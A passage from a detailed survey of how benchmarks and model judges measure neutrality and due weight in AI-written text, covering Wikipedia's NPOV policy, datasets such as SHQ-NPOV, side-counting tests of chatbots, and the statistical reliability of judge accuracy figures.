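Excess editing was the share of the code that a model changed minus the share that the smallest repair would change. Instructing models to keep as much of the original as possible lowered average excess editing from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of repairs that worked by 2.3 percentage points. A similar instruction, however, had lowered GPT-4's recall on biased sentences. Excess editing varied widely between models, and the latest releases did not always score lower than the ones they replaced.

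These results may not apply to prose, but the method could. A benchmark builder could insert a loaded word into a neutral sentence from a reviewed article, so that the smallest correction is known in advance. Planted words would probably be easier to spot than the bias editors find in practice, so this test would be better for measuring a model's unnecessary changes than its ability to find bias.

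Zhu and colleagues also read 100 working repairs that had changed far more than necessary. Of those they could classify, 82% contained unnecessary edits and the rest were valid alternatives. A similar check of the extra changes models make to biased sentences would show how many are errors.

### Retrieving the relevant policy first

The policy runs to about 15,000 words, most of which are irrelevant to any given sentence. *Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) tests whether models rewrite sentences better when they receive only the relevant parts. It uses 107 sentences from a noticeboard where Wikipedia's editors discuss neutrality disputes, each paired with an editor's description of what was wrong with it.

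The usual way to choose passages is to search for those most similar to the sentence, but similar subject matter does not make a rule relevant. For a sentence calling Hamas a "militant organization", the search returned advice on describing political movements. The rule that applied was about stating disputed descriptions in Wikipedia's own voice. Sun and colleagues' alternative has three steps:

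1. A model breaks the policy into more than 100 short rules, each with a condition and an action.
2. For each rule, a model decides whether the sentence meets the condition.
3. The rewriting model receives the sentence and the actions of the rules that apply.

The rewriting model was not given the editor's description of the problem. A model judge used that description to decide whether the rewrite had fully fixed the problem. This avoids treating one editor's wording as the only right answer, but it makes the score depend on the judge.

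| Guidance given to the rewriting model | Fixed by DeepSeek-V4 | Fixed by Qwen3-30B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| Most similar passages (best of four settings) | 60.8% | 58.9% |
| All the rules | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Only the rules that apply | 68.2% | 64.5% |

The instructions may explain part of the large gain from having any guidance. In the runs with guidance, the instructions told the model to leave the sentence unchanged if none of the guidance applied. If the runs without guidance used the same wording, a model that obeyed would have returned many sentences unchanged. Without guidance, Qwen scored 5.0 out of 5 for fluency and 4.9 for preserving the content, which fits this explanation.

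The benefit of selecting rules over supplying all of them is much less certain. For DeepSeek-V4, the difference is about five sentences out of 107. Two students also rated rewrites of 40 of the sentences without knowing which method had produced them. They were more lenient than the model judge, accepting 92% of the rewrites made with selected rules compared with its 70%, but they ranked the methods in the same order. Selecting rules did significantly better than retrieving similar passages, but not significantly better than supplying every rule. Selecting rules also requires a separate model decision for each rule, which adds up to more than 100 decisions per sentence.

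More guidance also led to heavier editing. The score for preserving the original content fell from 4.7 with no guidance to 4.1 with selected rules for DeepSeek-V4, and from 4.9 to 3.7 for Qwen. The instructions did not let the models add facts or sources, so they could attribute an opinion only if the sentence already named someone who held it. Where the right correction was to find and cite whoever held the opinion, the models could only soften or delete it.

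## Scoring a model's answers to contested questions

When a model answers a contested question, due weight matters as much as tone. There is no editor's correction to compare the answer with, so the test's designers must decide what a balanced answer looks like.

### Google's rated answers

Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind built the SHQ-NPOV dataset by hand for their 2025 paper, *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. It contains 300 questions with answers on 89 topics that are controversial in the United States, such as gun regulation and school uniforms. Each answer comes with a neutrality score and links to sources.

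Four writers from Brazil, France and the US produced the examples. They differed in religion and sexual orientation, though all were between 20 and 40 and had similar incomes. For a neutral answer, the process had four steps:

1. A writer chose a topic from the list, gathered reliable sources and drafted an answer. Some writers also asked friends or relatives who held radically different views to explain them.
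2. Other writers, usually two, criticised the draft. They pointed out missing arguments and slanted words.
3. The writer revised the draft until the critics approved it. The team eventually began dropping any draft that still lacked approval after two rounds of revision.
4. Annotators read the finished answer and scored it from 0 to 5.

Researching and drafting three neutral answers took one to two hours. The writers also wrote deliberately slanted answers, alternating between positions they agreed with and positions they opposed. Slanted answers were much quicker to write. Every writer reported some distress or loss of motivation during the project, so these quicker answers were a welcome break from arguing fairly for views they disliked.

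Three to five of the 14 annotators scored each answer, and an average of 3 or more was a pass. By that standard, 172 answers passed and 128 failed. Only 60 answers scored between 2 and 4, while 108 scored 2 or less and 132 scored at least 4. The set therefore has many clear examples of good and bad answers, but few of the middling quality that is hardest to judge.

The examples on lowering the US drinking age show what the scores mean.

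| Score | Content of the answer |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Complains that people under 21 can buy a gun, join the army and vote but cannot drink, and calls this senseless |
| 2 | Reports a strong movement for change and adds that most countries set the age at 18, but gives no argument for 21 |
| 4 | Gives both sides briefly: 18-year-olds can already drive, vote and be drafted, but young people need protection from alcohol |
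| 4.33 | Explains the current law, the argument that it reduces drinking and drug use and protects the developing brain, and the argument for matching the age of legal adulthood |

The answer that scored 2 has a calm tone but fails because of what it leaves out, so the annotators were judging more than wording. But neither passing answer indicates how much research supports each argument. The best one attributes support for a lower drinking age to "a growing number of people" without identifying them or giving a figure, and Wikipedia's editors have a tag for that sort of vague attribution.

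### The 1,190 test questions

To test models, Hoffmann and colleagues wrote ten question templates and applied them to the 89 topics plus 30 new ones, which gives 1,190 questions. Four of the templates are neutral, such as "Tell me more about gerrymandering". Three are worded in favour of the topic and three against it. Four of the ten also ask for the model's own opinion.

Some of the leading questions explicitly request one side. In one, the user endorses factory farming and asks for arguments in its favour. Google's 2023 model PaLM 2 replied with four arguments and nothing else, even though its instructions asked for a neutral point of view. After tuning, the model gave the arguments for factory farming and then the objections. The dataset's standard applies however the question leans, so a model can fail by doing exactly what the user asked. This standard makes sense for an encyclopedia,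 whose readers cannot request a one-sided article, but it is more questionable for a chatbot helping someone prepare for a debate.

The instruction quoted Wikipedia's definition of NPOV. The best tuning method added two stages of training. In the first, PaLM 2 was trained to imitate the 132 answers that had scored at least 4. In the second, a separate model was trained on all 300 examples to predict the annotators' scores, and PaLM 2 was then trained to write answers that this model would score highly. Both stages adjusted only a few million added parameters and left the original model unchanged. The table combines the results for the old and new topics.

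| Version of PaLM 2 | Neutral | Has supportive details | Oversimplified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction or tuning | 40.5% | 56.0% | 34.2% |
| Instruction only | 80.3% | 35.3% | 57.9% |
| Instruction and imitation of good answers | 97.1% | 60.3% | 31.3% |
| Instruction and both stages of training | 99.1% | 85.2% | 8.6% |

The last two columns distinguish among passing answers, which can score anywhere from 3 to 5. An answer that only reports that some people support a policy and others oppose it may be neutral but tell the reader very little. Linguists on the project therefore looked for features that separate passable answers from good ones. They considered seven and found two useful. Supportive details are facts, examples or context that back up the arguments, and oversimplification is the loss of important nuance.

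The instruction alone doubled the share of neutral answers but reduced the share with supporting detail, and well over half of the answers were oversimplified. A benchmark that measured only neutrality would have shown a straightforward improvement.

False details can also count. The fully tuned model wrote that the US tax authority classified cryptocurrency as property in 2022, but the authority did so in 2014. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their tuned models invent facts and that such a small training set is unlikely to fix this. The 85% figure therefore measures how informative the answers look, and someone would have to check the facts separately.

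The 30 new topics test whether a model has learned a general skill or only how to handle the topics in its training examples. The best method did equally well on both groups. When the team instead adjusted all of PaLM 2's parameters to imitate the good answers, 80% of its answers on the familiar topics had supportive details, but only 54% of those on new topics did. The questions on new topics used the same ten templates, so they are a weaker test of how the model would handle different phrasing.

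The 99% is also approximate, because another model labelled the answers. That model had agreed with the human scores on 95% of the 300 examples.

### Where this standard departs from Wikipedia's

The writers had read Wikipedia's policy and tried to follow it, but Hoffmann and colleagues deliberately changed several things. Answers are one or two paragraphs long because readers prefer short ones. The topics reflect American controversies. The team excluded questions on which scientists agree and questions that challenge the dignity of some group, and looked for ethical dilemmas on which large parts of the public disagree.

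The biggest change from Wikipedia's policy is that the team's standard does not rank scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones. The team wanted to reduce polarisation by helping readers understand people they disagree with. A widespread moral belief can therefore appear on an equal footing with peer-reviewed research, whereas Wikipedia weighs views by their support in reliable sources rather than among the public.

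A high score on this benchmark is not evidence that a model gives views their due weight. The definition in the rating model's instructions includes the word "proportionately", but the rating model receives only the question and the answer, not the sources. It can detect that a side is missing, but it can judge proportion only from what it learned about the subject in training.

Leaving out questions of scientific consensus removes the cases in which equal treatment does the most harm, but it is difficult to leave them all out. Alternative medicine is one of the 30 new topics, and the fully tuned model first wrote that some people believe it can work while others believe it is unproven. The model later wrote that evidence is lacking for many conditions, but the opening still presents a question of evidence as a difference of belief. For a treatment that has failed in trials, this would break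 the rule against stating facts as opinions.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tests for this kind of false balance with prompts that express varying degrees of scepticism about settled science. None of the three models tested started treating the science as open to question. A model judge's scores for false balance stayed near the bottom of a four-point scale at every level of scepticism. A finer measure, based on wording, showed that Meta's Llama used more consensus-asserting language when prompts were sceptical, with its index rising from 0.066 to 0.185. Scores on questions like these would complement SHQ-NPOV, because a model that had learned always to present two sides would do well on SHQ-NPOV but badly on these questions.

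### Checking an answer against a supplied list of arguments

An earlier Google study supplied the views to be included in each answer, so it did not have to judge which ones belonged. For *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) took arguments from ProCon, a website run by Britannica that lists the main points for and against on 72 disputed questions. They gave a model one, two or three arguments from each side and told it to write an answer that used all of them and added no others.

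An answer can then go wrong in two ways. It may include an argument that was not on the list (a hallucination) or completely omit one that was (a coverage error). These errors were uncommon, appearing in about 20% of answers even when the researchers made the model's output more random. To get more examples without writing faulty answers, they took correct answers and changed the lists. Adding an argument to the list creates a coverage error, and removing one creates a hallucination. This produced 667 more examples.

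They compared three automatic detectors. One measures how many words the answer and the list share. Another, called salience, estimates how strongly each word on the list influenced the words the model wrote. The third is a language model trained on correct answers and artificial errors. The table gives each detector's AUC, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen faulty answer as more likely to be faulty than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

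| Detector | Invented argument | Omitted argument | Ambiguous invention | Ambiguous omission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared words | 0.840 | 0.795 | 0.814 | 0.834 |
| Salience | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.772 | 0.755 |
| Trained language model | 0.953 | 0.905 | 0.851 | 0.756 |

The trained model was best at finding whole arguments that the answer had added or dropped. It did much worse on ambiguous omissions, where a simple word comparison did better. The ambiguous cases include answers that drop part of an argument, repeat one, or attribute it to the wrong side. Chang and colleagues treat these results as inconclusive because the category is mixed and people often disagreed on it.

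The ambiguous errors may matter most for due weight. In one, "consensus" became "unanimity". The answer still includes every argument, but it exaggerates how widely people accept one of them.

The method tests whether a model's answer follows the list of arguments it was given, and any bias in the list carries over into the answer. The researchers always supplied equal numbers of arguments for and against, regardless of the evidence. They acknowledge that their approach cannot determine when an answer should attribute a point to "many experts" and when to "a few experts", and that the wrong choice can elevate fringe arguments.

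### Counting the sides

Another way to test balance is to ask an open question and record which political sides the answer presents. The Washington Post ran such a test on six chatbots in June 2026, according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). The table gives the figures from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
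| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Every model, including Arya, which Gab markets as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones.

A result like this can reveal real breaches of NPOV. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, though reliable sources document serious arguments on both sides. An answer that gives only one side omits a significant view, and readers can see this without carefully measuring how much weight the sources give each side.

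The test is less informative about answers that do include both sides. When asked whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. Counting sides rewards this answer even if reliable sources give the argument no prominence. The Decoder similarly objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

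Anthropic's "Paired Prompts" test compares a model's answers to two opposite requests, such as to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens US healthcare and to argue that it weakens it, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*. One part of the score depends on whether the two essays are equally detailed and engaged. A one-sided essay is acceptable if its counterpart is just as good, whereas SHQ-NPOV would mark both essays as failures. Paired prompts are a sensible way to test whether a chatbot helps users of different politics equally, but they don't test due weight, because the evidence for the two claims may not be equally strong.

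### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Dividing opinion into left and right also hides disagreement within each camp. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead surveyed a representative group of 1,208 people in the US, who rated how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their own views. The researchers then grouped participants by opinion. A model's score is the share of groups whose ratings reach a threshold, so an answer that satisfies two groups out of five gets 0.4. On average, models scored between 0.35 and 0.41.

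This is a measure of coverage, which a model could raise by listing every view it can think of. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends pairing it with validity:

- coverage = |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*H*|
- validity = |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*M*|

Coverage is the share of views people hold or consider defensible that appear in the model's answer. Validity is the share of views in the answer that people hold or consider defensible. These are recall and precision applied to views. If people hold five views and a model lists ten, including all five, its coverage is 100% and its validity is 50%. The scorer has to merge paraphrases before calculating either measure, or the same view will count several times.

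*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between this benchmark's representation scores and political neutrality. This is probably because people feel better represented by an answer that agrees with them than by one that also explains their opponents' view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) used the same questions and averaged the predicted ratings. It reports that this scoring often favours an answer that takes one stance over one that presents several.

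Such surveys also measure public opinion, not how prominent a view is in reliable sources. If a tenth of participants believed that vaccines cause autism, they could form a group, and an answer that reflected the medical literature would lose points for not representing them.

### What a test of due weight needs

Putting the word "proportionately" in a model judge's instructions doesn't solve the problem. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had models rate articles from Wikipedia and xAI's Grokipedia, using a definition of neutrality that covered proportion and fringe views. When the researchers repeated part of the test without the definition, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. The ratings seem to have depended mostly on what the models already treated as neutral.

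A test of due weight needs a list of the claims in the answer, a defined body of sources, and a measure of how prominent each view is in those sources. These benchmarks either lack these things or have them only in part.

Extracting claims is the most developed part of scoring. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which breaks people's free-form responses into single opinions, groups similar ones and has a model check which groups an answer expresses. *Wiki Live Challenge* extracts facts from 100 recent Wikipedia Good articles and looks for them in articles that AI research agents wrote on the same subjects. An agent using GPT-5 scored 54 out of 100 for neutrality, earning a point each time a model judge preferred its article to Wikipedia's on some criterion, but its articles contained only 21% of Wikipedia's facts. An article that omits four-fifths of the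 facts may well omit important views too, so the high neutrality score probably reflects tone more than balance. The fact count can't show whether important views are missing, because it gives a major finding and a minor date equal weight.

The sources have to suit the question. Johnson and colleagues suggest comparing coverage of recent events with news reports, and coverage of historical or scientific subjects with textbooks or expert-written encyclopedias. The test maker should fix the rules for including sources before seeing any model's answers. Otherwise it is too easy to choose sources that make a favoured answer look balanced.

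Measuring prominence is the hardest part. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, a study of news summaries, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) come close to measuring it. They gave 13 models sets of articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, then scored each summary in several ways. One score is highest when the three camps get equal shares of the summary, and another is highest when their shares match the mix of articles supplied. If six of ten articles come from the left, a summary cannot get a perfect score on both. The second score is closer to due weight.

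Huang and colleagues' method has some weaknesses as a model for a due-weight test. Its labels describe the publisher, but Johnson and colleagues warn that a source's slant varies considerably from story to story. The method also estimates the mix of views in a summary from a classifier's confidence, but 90% confidence that a summary leans left does not mean that 90% of its content does. And ten articles repeating one press release would count ten times, though they add little to the prominence of a view.

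*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) measures proportions by content instead of by publisher. It groups the points readers make in book reviews, then checks whether a model's reviews include each group and whether they do so about as often as people's reviews do. When told to write as different people, Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics readers raised, in fairly similar proportions. Models covered far fewer of the readers' perspectives, meaning the combinations of points that appear together in a review. Replacing the reviews with reliable sources would bring this method close to what Wikipedia's policy requires.

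An invented example shows how a proportional score differs from the others. Suppose that three views take up 70%, 25% and 5% of the discussion in the chosen sources. If *s*ᵢ is a view's share of the sources and *a*ᵢ its share of the answer, a simple measure of the mismatch is:

distance = ½ × Σ |*s*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ|

| Answer | View A | View B | View C | Coverage | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
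| Two sides, treated equally | 50% | 50% | 0% | 67% | 25 points |
| Three views, treated almost equally | 34% | 33% | 33% | 100% | 36 points |
| Mostly the majority view | 75% | 25% | 0% | 67% | 5 points |

All three answers would pass a test that only checks whether an answer gives more than one side. The second answer scores highest on coverage but is the least proportionate, because it gives a third of its space to a view that barely appears in the sources. The third answer omits that view and is by far the closest to the sources.

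The distances are more precise than the policy supports, since it gives no percentages. They also work poorly for short answers, because a 5% share of a 150-word reply is seven or eight words, hardly enough to state a view. A test maker could instead use the three levels in Jimmy Wales's rough method (majority, significant minority and tiny minority). Annotators would then have to agree only on each view's level, and the test could penalise an answer that puts a view at the wrong level.

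## Whether a language model can judge neutrality

Hoffmann and colleagues compared 14 versions of PaLM 2 on 1,190 questions, which produced more than 16,000 answers. Having three people rate each answer would have required about 50,000 ratings. They used a model judge instead, as any benchmark of that size must. The reliability of the scores depends on how well the judge recognises bias. Researchers have tested model judges on single sentences, short answers and whole articles, with accuracy ranging from little better than guessing to 95%.

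### Recognising biased sentences

Ashkinaze and colleagues had GPT-4 (a January 2024 version), ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium label 300 sentences from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus as biased or neutral. Half of the sentences were biased and half had been corrected by editors. The study used three definitions of neutrality. One contained none of Wikipedia's rules, one listed the five principles, and one covered only biased language. Each model labelled the same 300 sentences twice with each definition, once with ten labelled examples from the same subject area and once without, for a total of 18 conditions.

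Average accuracy was 58%, where guessing would give 50%. ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 55% and GPT-4 61%. The best of the 18 conditions was GPT-4 with the five principles and no examples, at 63%. No model did significantly better with one set of instructions than with another.

The best result in the study's abstract, 64%, comes from a side experiment. GPT-4 wrote reasons for the labels of 20 example sentences, then saw those examples and reasons before judging new sentences. The team tested it on about 90 sentences, the 30% of 300 that they had held back, so the margin of error is about 10 points either way. The 64% is therefore no evidence of an improvement on 63%.

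The models also made different kinds of errors. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 labelled 83% of the sentences biased. Given its accuracy, it must have flagged roughly 87% of the biased sentences and 79% of the neutral ones. With examples, it labelled 59% biased. Mistral-Medium labelled many biased sentences neutral, while GPT-4 made both kinds of error about equally often. Two of these models could therefore give the same chatbot very different neutrality scores, although their accuracy differs by only a few points.

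All three models tended to mark sentences as biased for containing loaded words, even when the sentences attributed those words to someone else. One neutral sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a "hypocrite" over armed guards in schools. GPT-4 marked it as biased and explained that it stated an opinion as a fact. But the sentence attributes the opinion to the advertisement, as the policy requires. Mistral-Medium made the same mistake with a sentence reporting that Iran's rulers had denounced the necktie as a symbol of Western oppression. A judge with this fault would mark down answers to contested questions for accurately describing heated disputes.

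Some of the apparent errors may be sound judgements. The models correctly classified 63% of the biased sentences but only 53% of the neutral ones. The sentences labelled neutral were editors' corrections, which can still contain some bias, and the models were instructed to count even a slight violation as bias. A model that followed this instruction would flag "one of the deepest games in the world", which would be scored as an error because the sentence was labelled neutral.

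### The same model with different instructions

*Evaluating LLM-Based Bias Detection on Wikipedia* (Ahamed, Wang and Matthews, 2026) repeated the exercise with three of Anthropic's Claude models and 400 sentences from the same corpus. The simplest prompt only asked whether a sentence was biased or neutral. The other prompts added a short version of the policy, then explanations of each rule, then examples. In the table, the number in brackets is the share of sentences the model flagged as biased, calculated from the study's precision and recall. The correct share was 50%.

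| Prompt | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 58.0% (53%) | 63.0% (30%) | 51.75% (6%) |
| Short policy | 56.0% (88%) | 65.0% (60%) | 67.75% (42%) |
| Policy with explanations | 56.5% (82%) | 65.5% (53%) | 69.0% (49%) |
| Policy with explanations and examples | 60.0% (67%) | 63.5% (59%) | 67.0% (46%) |

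Sonnet 4.5 with the explained policy had the best result, 69.0%. Without any policy text, the same model called 378 of the 400 sentences neutral and did little better than guessing. With the explained policy, it caught 137 biased sentences instead of 15, but wrongly flagged 60 neutral sentences instead of 7.

Ahamed and colleagues' conclusion that the wording of the prompt matters more than anything else is true of Sonnet 4.5, but the accuracy of the other two models varied by only 2.5 and 4 points. The wording did affect how readily all three flagged a sentence. Claude 3 Haiku went from flagging about half the sentences to nearly nine in ten, while its accuracy hardly changed.

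It is also unclear whether the policy text caused Sonnet's improvement. Every prompt except the simplest told the model to act as an expert Wikipedia editor and to count even slight violations as bias. The second instruction alone could have led a cautious model to flag more bias. In the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues, even the prompt that gave a definition without Wikipedia's rules included that instruction, and the policy text made no significant difference. Testing a prompt with the instruction but no policy text would settle the question with little effort.

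The explained policy also omits a rule. It lists four but not the one against stating facts as opinions. One example in the longest prompt treats "proves that climate change is real" as a violation and corrects it to "indicates climate change". A judge that learned from this example might reward hedging a settled fact. Another example is almost identical to the "hypocrite" case, and corrects "Obama is a hypocrite" to a statement that critics called him one. Adding the examples still did not raise Sonnet's accuracy.

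The 69% is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 63%. Ahamed and colleagues used sentences that editors had left unchanged as their neutral examples. These are easier to tell from biased sentences than corrected sentences are, so some of the six-point difference may reflect the easier test.

### Margins of error and wrong labels

For a test of *n* sentences on which a judge gets a share *p* right, the usual 95% margin of error is:

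margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin of error for a score of 69% on 400 sentences is about 4.5 points, so the model's accuracy on similar sentences could plausibly be between 64.5% and 73.5%. Sonnet's scores with the short policy and with the examples both fall inside that range. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 8,200 sentences, and the corpus has more than enough. GPT-4's best score in the earlier study, which used 300 sentences, has a margin of about 5.5 points. Asking about the same sentences 18 times adds much less certainty than asking about new ones, because most of the sentences were either easy for every model or hard for every model.

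The evidence on individual subjects is much weaker. Ahamed and colleagues sorted their sentences into nine groups by keyword and reported that Sonnet disagreed with the editors on 64.3% of medical sentences, compared with 31.0% overall. But there were only 14 medical sentences, and Sonnet disagreed on nine of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 84%. The worst of nine small groups will also often look bad by chance. Ahamed and colleagues acknowledge that the groups are small but still recommend special treatment for medical text.

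The figures for the groups also contain errors. The printed disagreement rate for the nine legal sentences is 31.4%, but two disagreements would give 22.2% and three would give 33.3%, so 31.4% is impossible. The 35.2% for 63 cultural sentences is impossible for the same reason. These figures are therefore not a reliable basis for deciding which subjects a judge can handle, although the overall accuracy agrees with the published counts.

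Wrong labels lower a judge's score as well. By the formula given earlier for random label errors, if 10% of the labels are wrong, a judge that is really right 75% of the time scores:

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70

With noise at that level, a score of 69% would mean a true accuracy of about 74%, so the noise lowers the judge's score by about five points. About 29% of the labels would have to be wrong for a judge with 95% true accuracy to score only 69%. That is well above the published estimates of how many corrections have nothing to do with bias. However, those estimates don't count sentences that are biased only in context, which a judge can't recognise if it sees only one sentence.

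### Why a judge scored 95% on written answers

Hoffmann and colleagues used Google's 2024 model Gemini 1.5 to classify whether answers to contested questions were neutral. Its labels matched the annotators' on 95% of the 300 hand-written answers in SHQ-NPOV. Its AUC was 0.979, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

Gemini may have reached 95% accuracy because the answers were easy to judge. Of the 300 answers, 88 had an average score of 1 or less and 132 had at least 4, so 220 were near one end of the scale or the other. An accuracy of 95% means about 15 errors. Even if Gemini made all of them on the other 80 answers, it was right about 65 of those, or 81%. A judge that was perfect on the 220 extreme answers and guessed on the rest would have scored only 87% overall.

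The easy answers explain only part of the result. It is less clear how well Gemini judged the 60 answers closest to the pass mark, which scored between 2 and 4. If all 15 errors were among them, Gemini was right on 75% of these answers, while a judge that passed all 60 would have been right on 67%. Publishing accuracy for each range of scores would show how well Gemini did on them.

Several other differences probably helped. An answer of one or two paragraphs gives a judge far more evidence than a sentence does, and a missing side is easy to notice. The writers also deliberately slanted many of the failing answers. The labels are better too, because an average of several trained annotators' judgments is more reliable than one editor's decision. For the same reason, Hoffmann and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they call Gemini more accurate than the annotators. Individual annotators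 matched the panel's verdict about 91% of the time, so Gemini beat a typical single annotator, but nobody compared it with a second panel.

The 95% figure also combines two kinds of error. If all 15 errors were slanted answers that Gemini passed, it passed 12% of the 128 that should have failed. If they were all neutral answers that it failed, it failed 9% of the 172 that should have passed. The first kind of error raises a model's benchmark score, and the second lowers it. Gemini later labelled 99% of the best PaLM 2 version's answers as neutral, which would not have happened if it routinely failed 9% of neutral answers. Either it was unusually accurate on those answers, or its errors were mostly slanted answers that it passed. In the second case, some of the answers in that 99% would be slanted.

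### Four judges and two encyclopedias

Judging neutrality is harder with whole articles. In July 2026, a team at Ghent University released *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, which compares Wikipedia with the encyclopedia that xAI generates with its Grok model. The team started with 9,752 people who had served in governments between 2016 and 2023. They kept the 1,394 who had a long enough article in both encyclopedias and whose party's ideology political scientists had scored. Four models then rated the March 2026 version of each article once, on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour.

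| Judge | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | 15% |
| Grok 4 | 70% | 66% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 87% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90% | 84% |

All four judges, including Grok, rated Wikipedia's articles neutral more often than the other encyclopedia's. But they disagreed widely about how many articles were neutral across both encyclopedias, from 25% for Claude to 87% for DeepSeek. All four gave the same rating to only 24% of articles, though their ratings were within one point of each other for 88%. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.40.

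Much of this disagreement is about strictness. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek rated 87% neutral, so they could not have agreed on more than 38%, even if they had ranked the articles in the same order. The choice of judge mattered more than the politics of the person described. Claude rated Grokipedia's articles 0.47 points more favourable than Mistral did, while moving a politician's party one standard deviation to the economic right raised the rating by 0.22 points. No other ideological measure had a larger effect.

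The ranking of the two encyclopedias is therefore more believable than any of the percentages, but the judges' instructions defined neutrality in terms close to Wikipedia's own policy, which could favour Wikipedia. Most ratings stayed the same when the team removed the definition, which rules out the wording of the prompt as the main cause of the ranking. The models may still favour Wikipedia if they learned in training to treat its style as the normal way to write a neutral biography.

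The team regards Grok's verdict on its own encyclopedia as evidence that the bias is in the text. The verdict does count against simple favouritism, but Grok also showed the smallest gap between the two encyclopedias, which is what mild favouritism would produce. A preference for Wikipedia's style could also affect all four judges. Length may matter too, because Grokipedia's articles averaged about 6,500 words, and earlier studies found them much longer than Wikipedia's, so they have more room for a passage that a judge would mark down.

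The judges also had no sources to compare the articles with, so they may sometimes have rated an article "biased in favour" when it accurately summarised favourable sources. The team did not compare any of the ratings with human ratings, and lists this as a limitation. If experienced editors rated a few hundred articles, their ratings would show whether Claude was too strict or DeepSeek too lenient.

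### Results from late 2026

The newest model in the two sentence-level studies is Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. *BAIT* (October 2026) covers a related task, testing whether models can find wording in news articles that may trigger a cognitive bias in the reader. Without examples, F1 ranged from 0.45 for DeepSeek-V4 to 0.62 for Grok 4.5. With ten examples, all six models scored between 0.64 and 0.69, and Kimi K3, Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest.

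Two human annotators scored 0.745 against each other, which is a fairer target for the models than 100%, and the best models came within about six points of it. The models were much worse at finding every bias in an article, and identified the exact set at most 13% of the time. The examples helped DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Opus 4.8 the most, whereas the gain for GPT-5.6 was not statistically significant. Many of these triggers would presumably also violate NPOV, but the standards differ, so a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

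The highest recent figure for neutrality itself comes from Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, also released in October. They work mostly at Forum AI, which builds automatic judges from the standards of human experts. Their method has four steps:

1. Interview senior experts about real model answers, and turn their reasoning into written standards.
2. Have other experts, such as experienced journalists, label answers by those standards. A senior expert settles disagreements, and a larger group votes on the hardest ones.
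3. Adjust the model judge until its agreement with the experts stops improving or matches their agreement with each other. The standards stay fixed during this step.
4. Test the judge on answers held back for the purpose.

On the test set of AI answers about the news, the experts agreed with each other about neutrality at 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, and the judge's F1 against their consensus was 0.86. F1 depends on the mix of answers, so this result may not be as much better than the sentence results as it looks. If 75% of the answers were neutral and F1 measured how well the judge found them, a judge that called every answer neutral would also score 0.86. Goldfarb and colleagues keep their test questions private so that developers cannot train for them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

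Another way to make a judge is to train a model on editors' labels. *Subjective Multi-Bias Detection with Large Language Models* describes a classifier built on Meta's Llama 2 that identifies the type of bias in sentences from WIKIBIAS. Its average F1 was 0.59, compared with 0.33 for an older kind of model. The classifier did best on framing bias (0.75) and worst on demographic bias (0.49), which has the fewest examples. The paper appeared in August 2026, but the team did the work in 2023, so the results are a poor guide to what training could achieve now.

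### Checking a judge before using it

A benchmark builder should have people label a sample of the answers that the judge will score, with extra answers from close to the pass mark, because a judge can agree well with people overall and still misclassify answers near the mark. *Framing the Narrative* (September 2026) compared a panel of three model judges with human ratings of 200 answers. The correlation was 0.85, and 95% of the ratings were within one point, but the panel and the people placed only 80.5% of the answers on the same side of neutral. For a benchmark that reports the share of neutral answers, the relevant figure is 80.5%. Correlation also can't detect a constant error, because a judge that scored every answer one point too high would still correlate perfectly with people.

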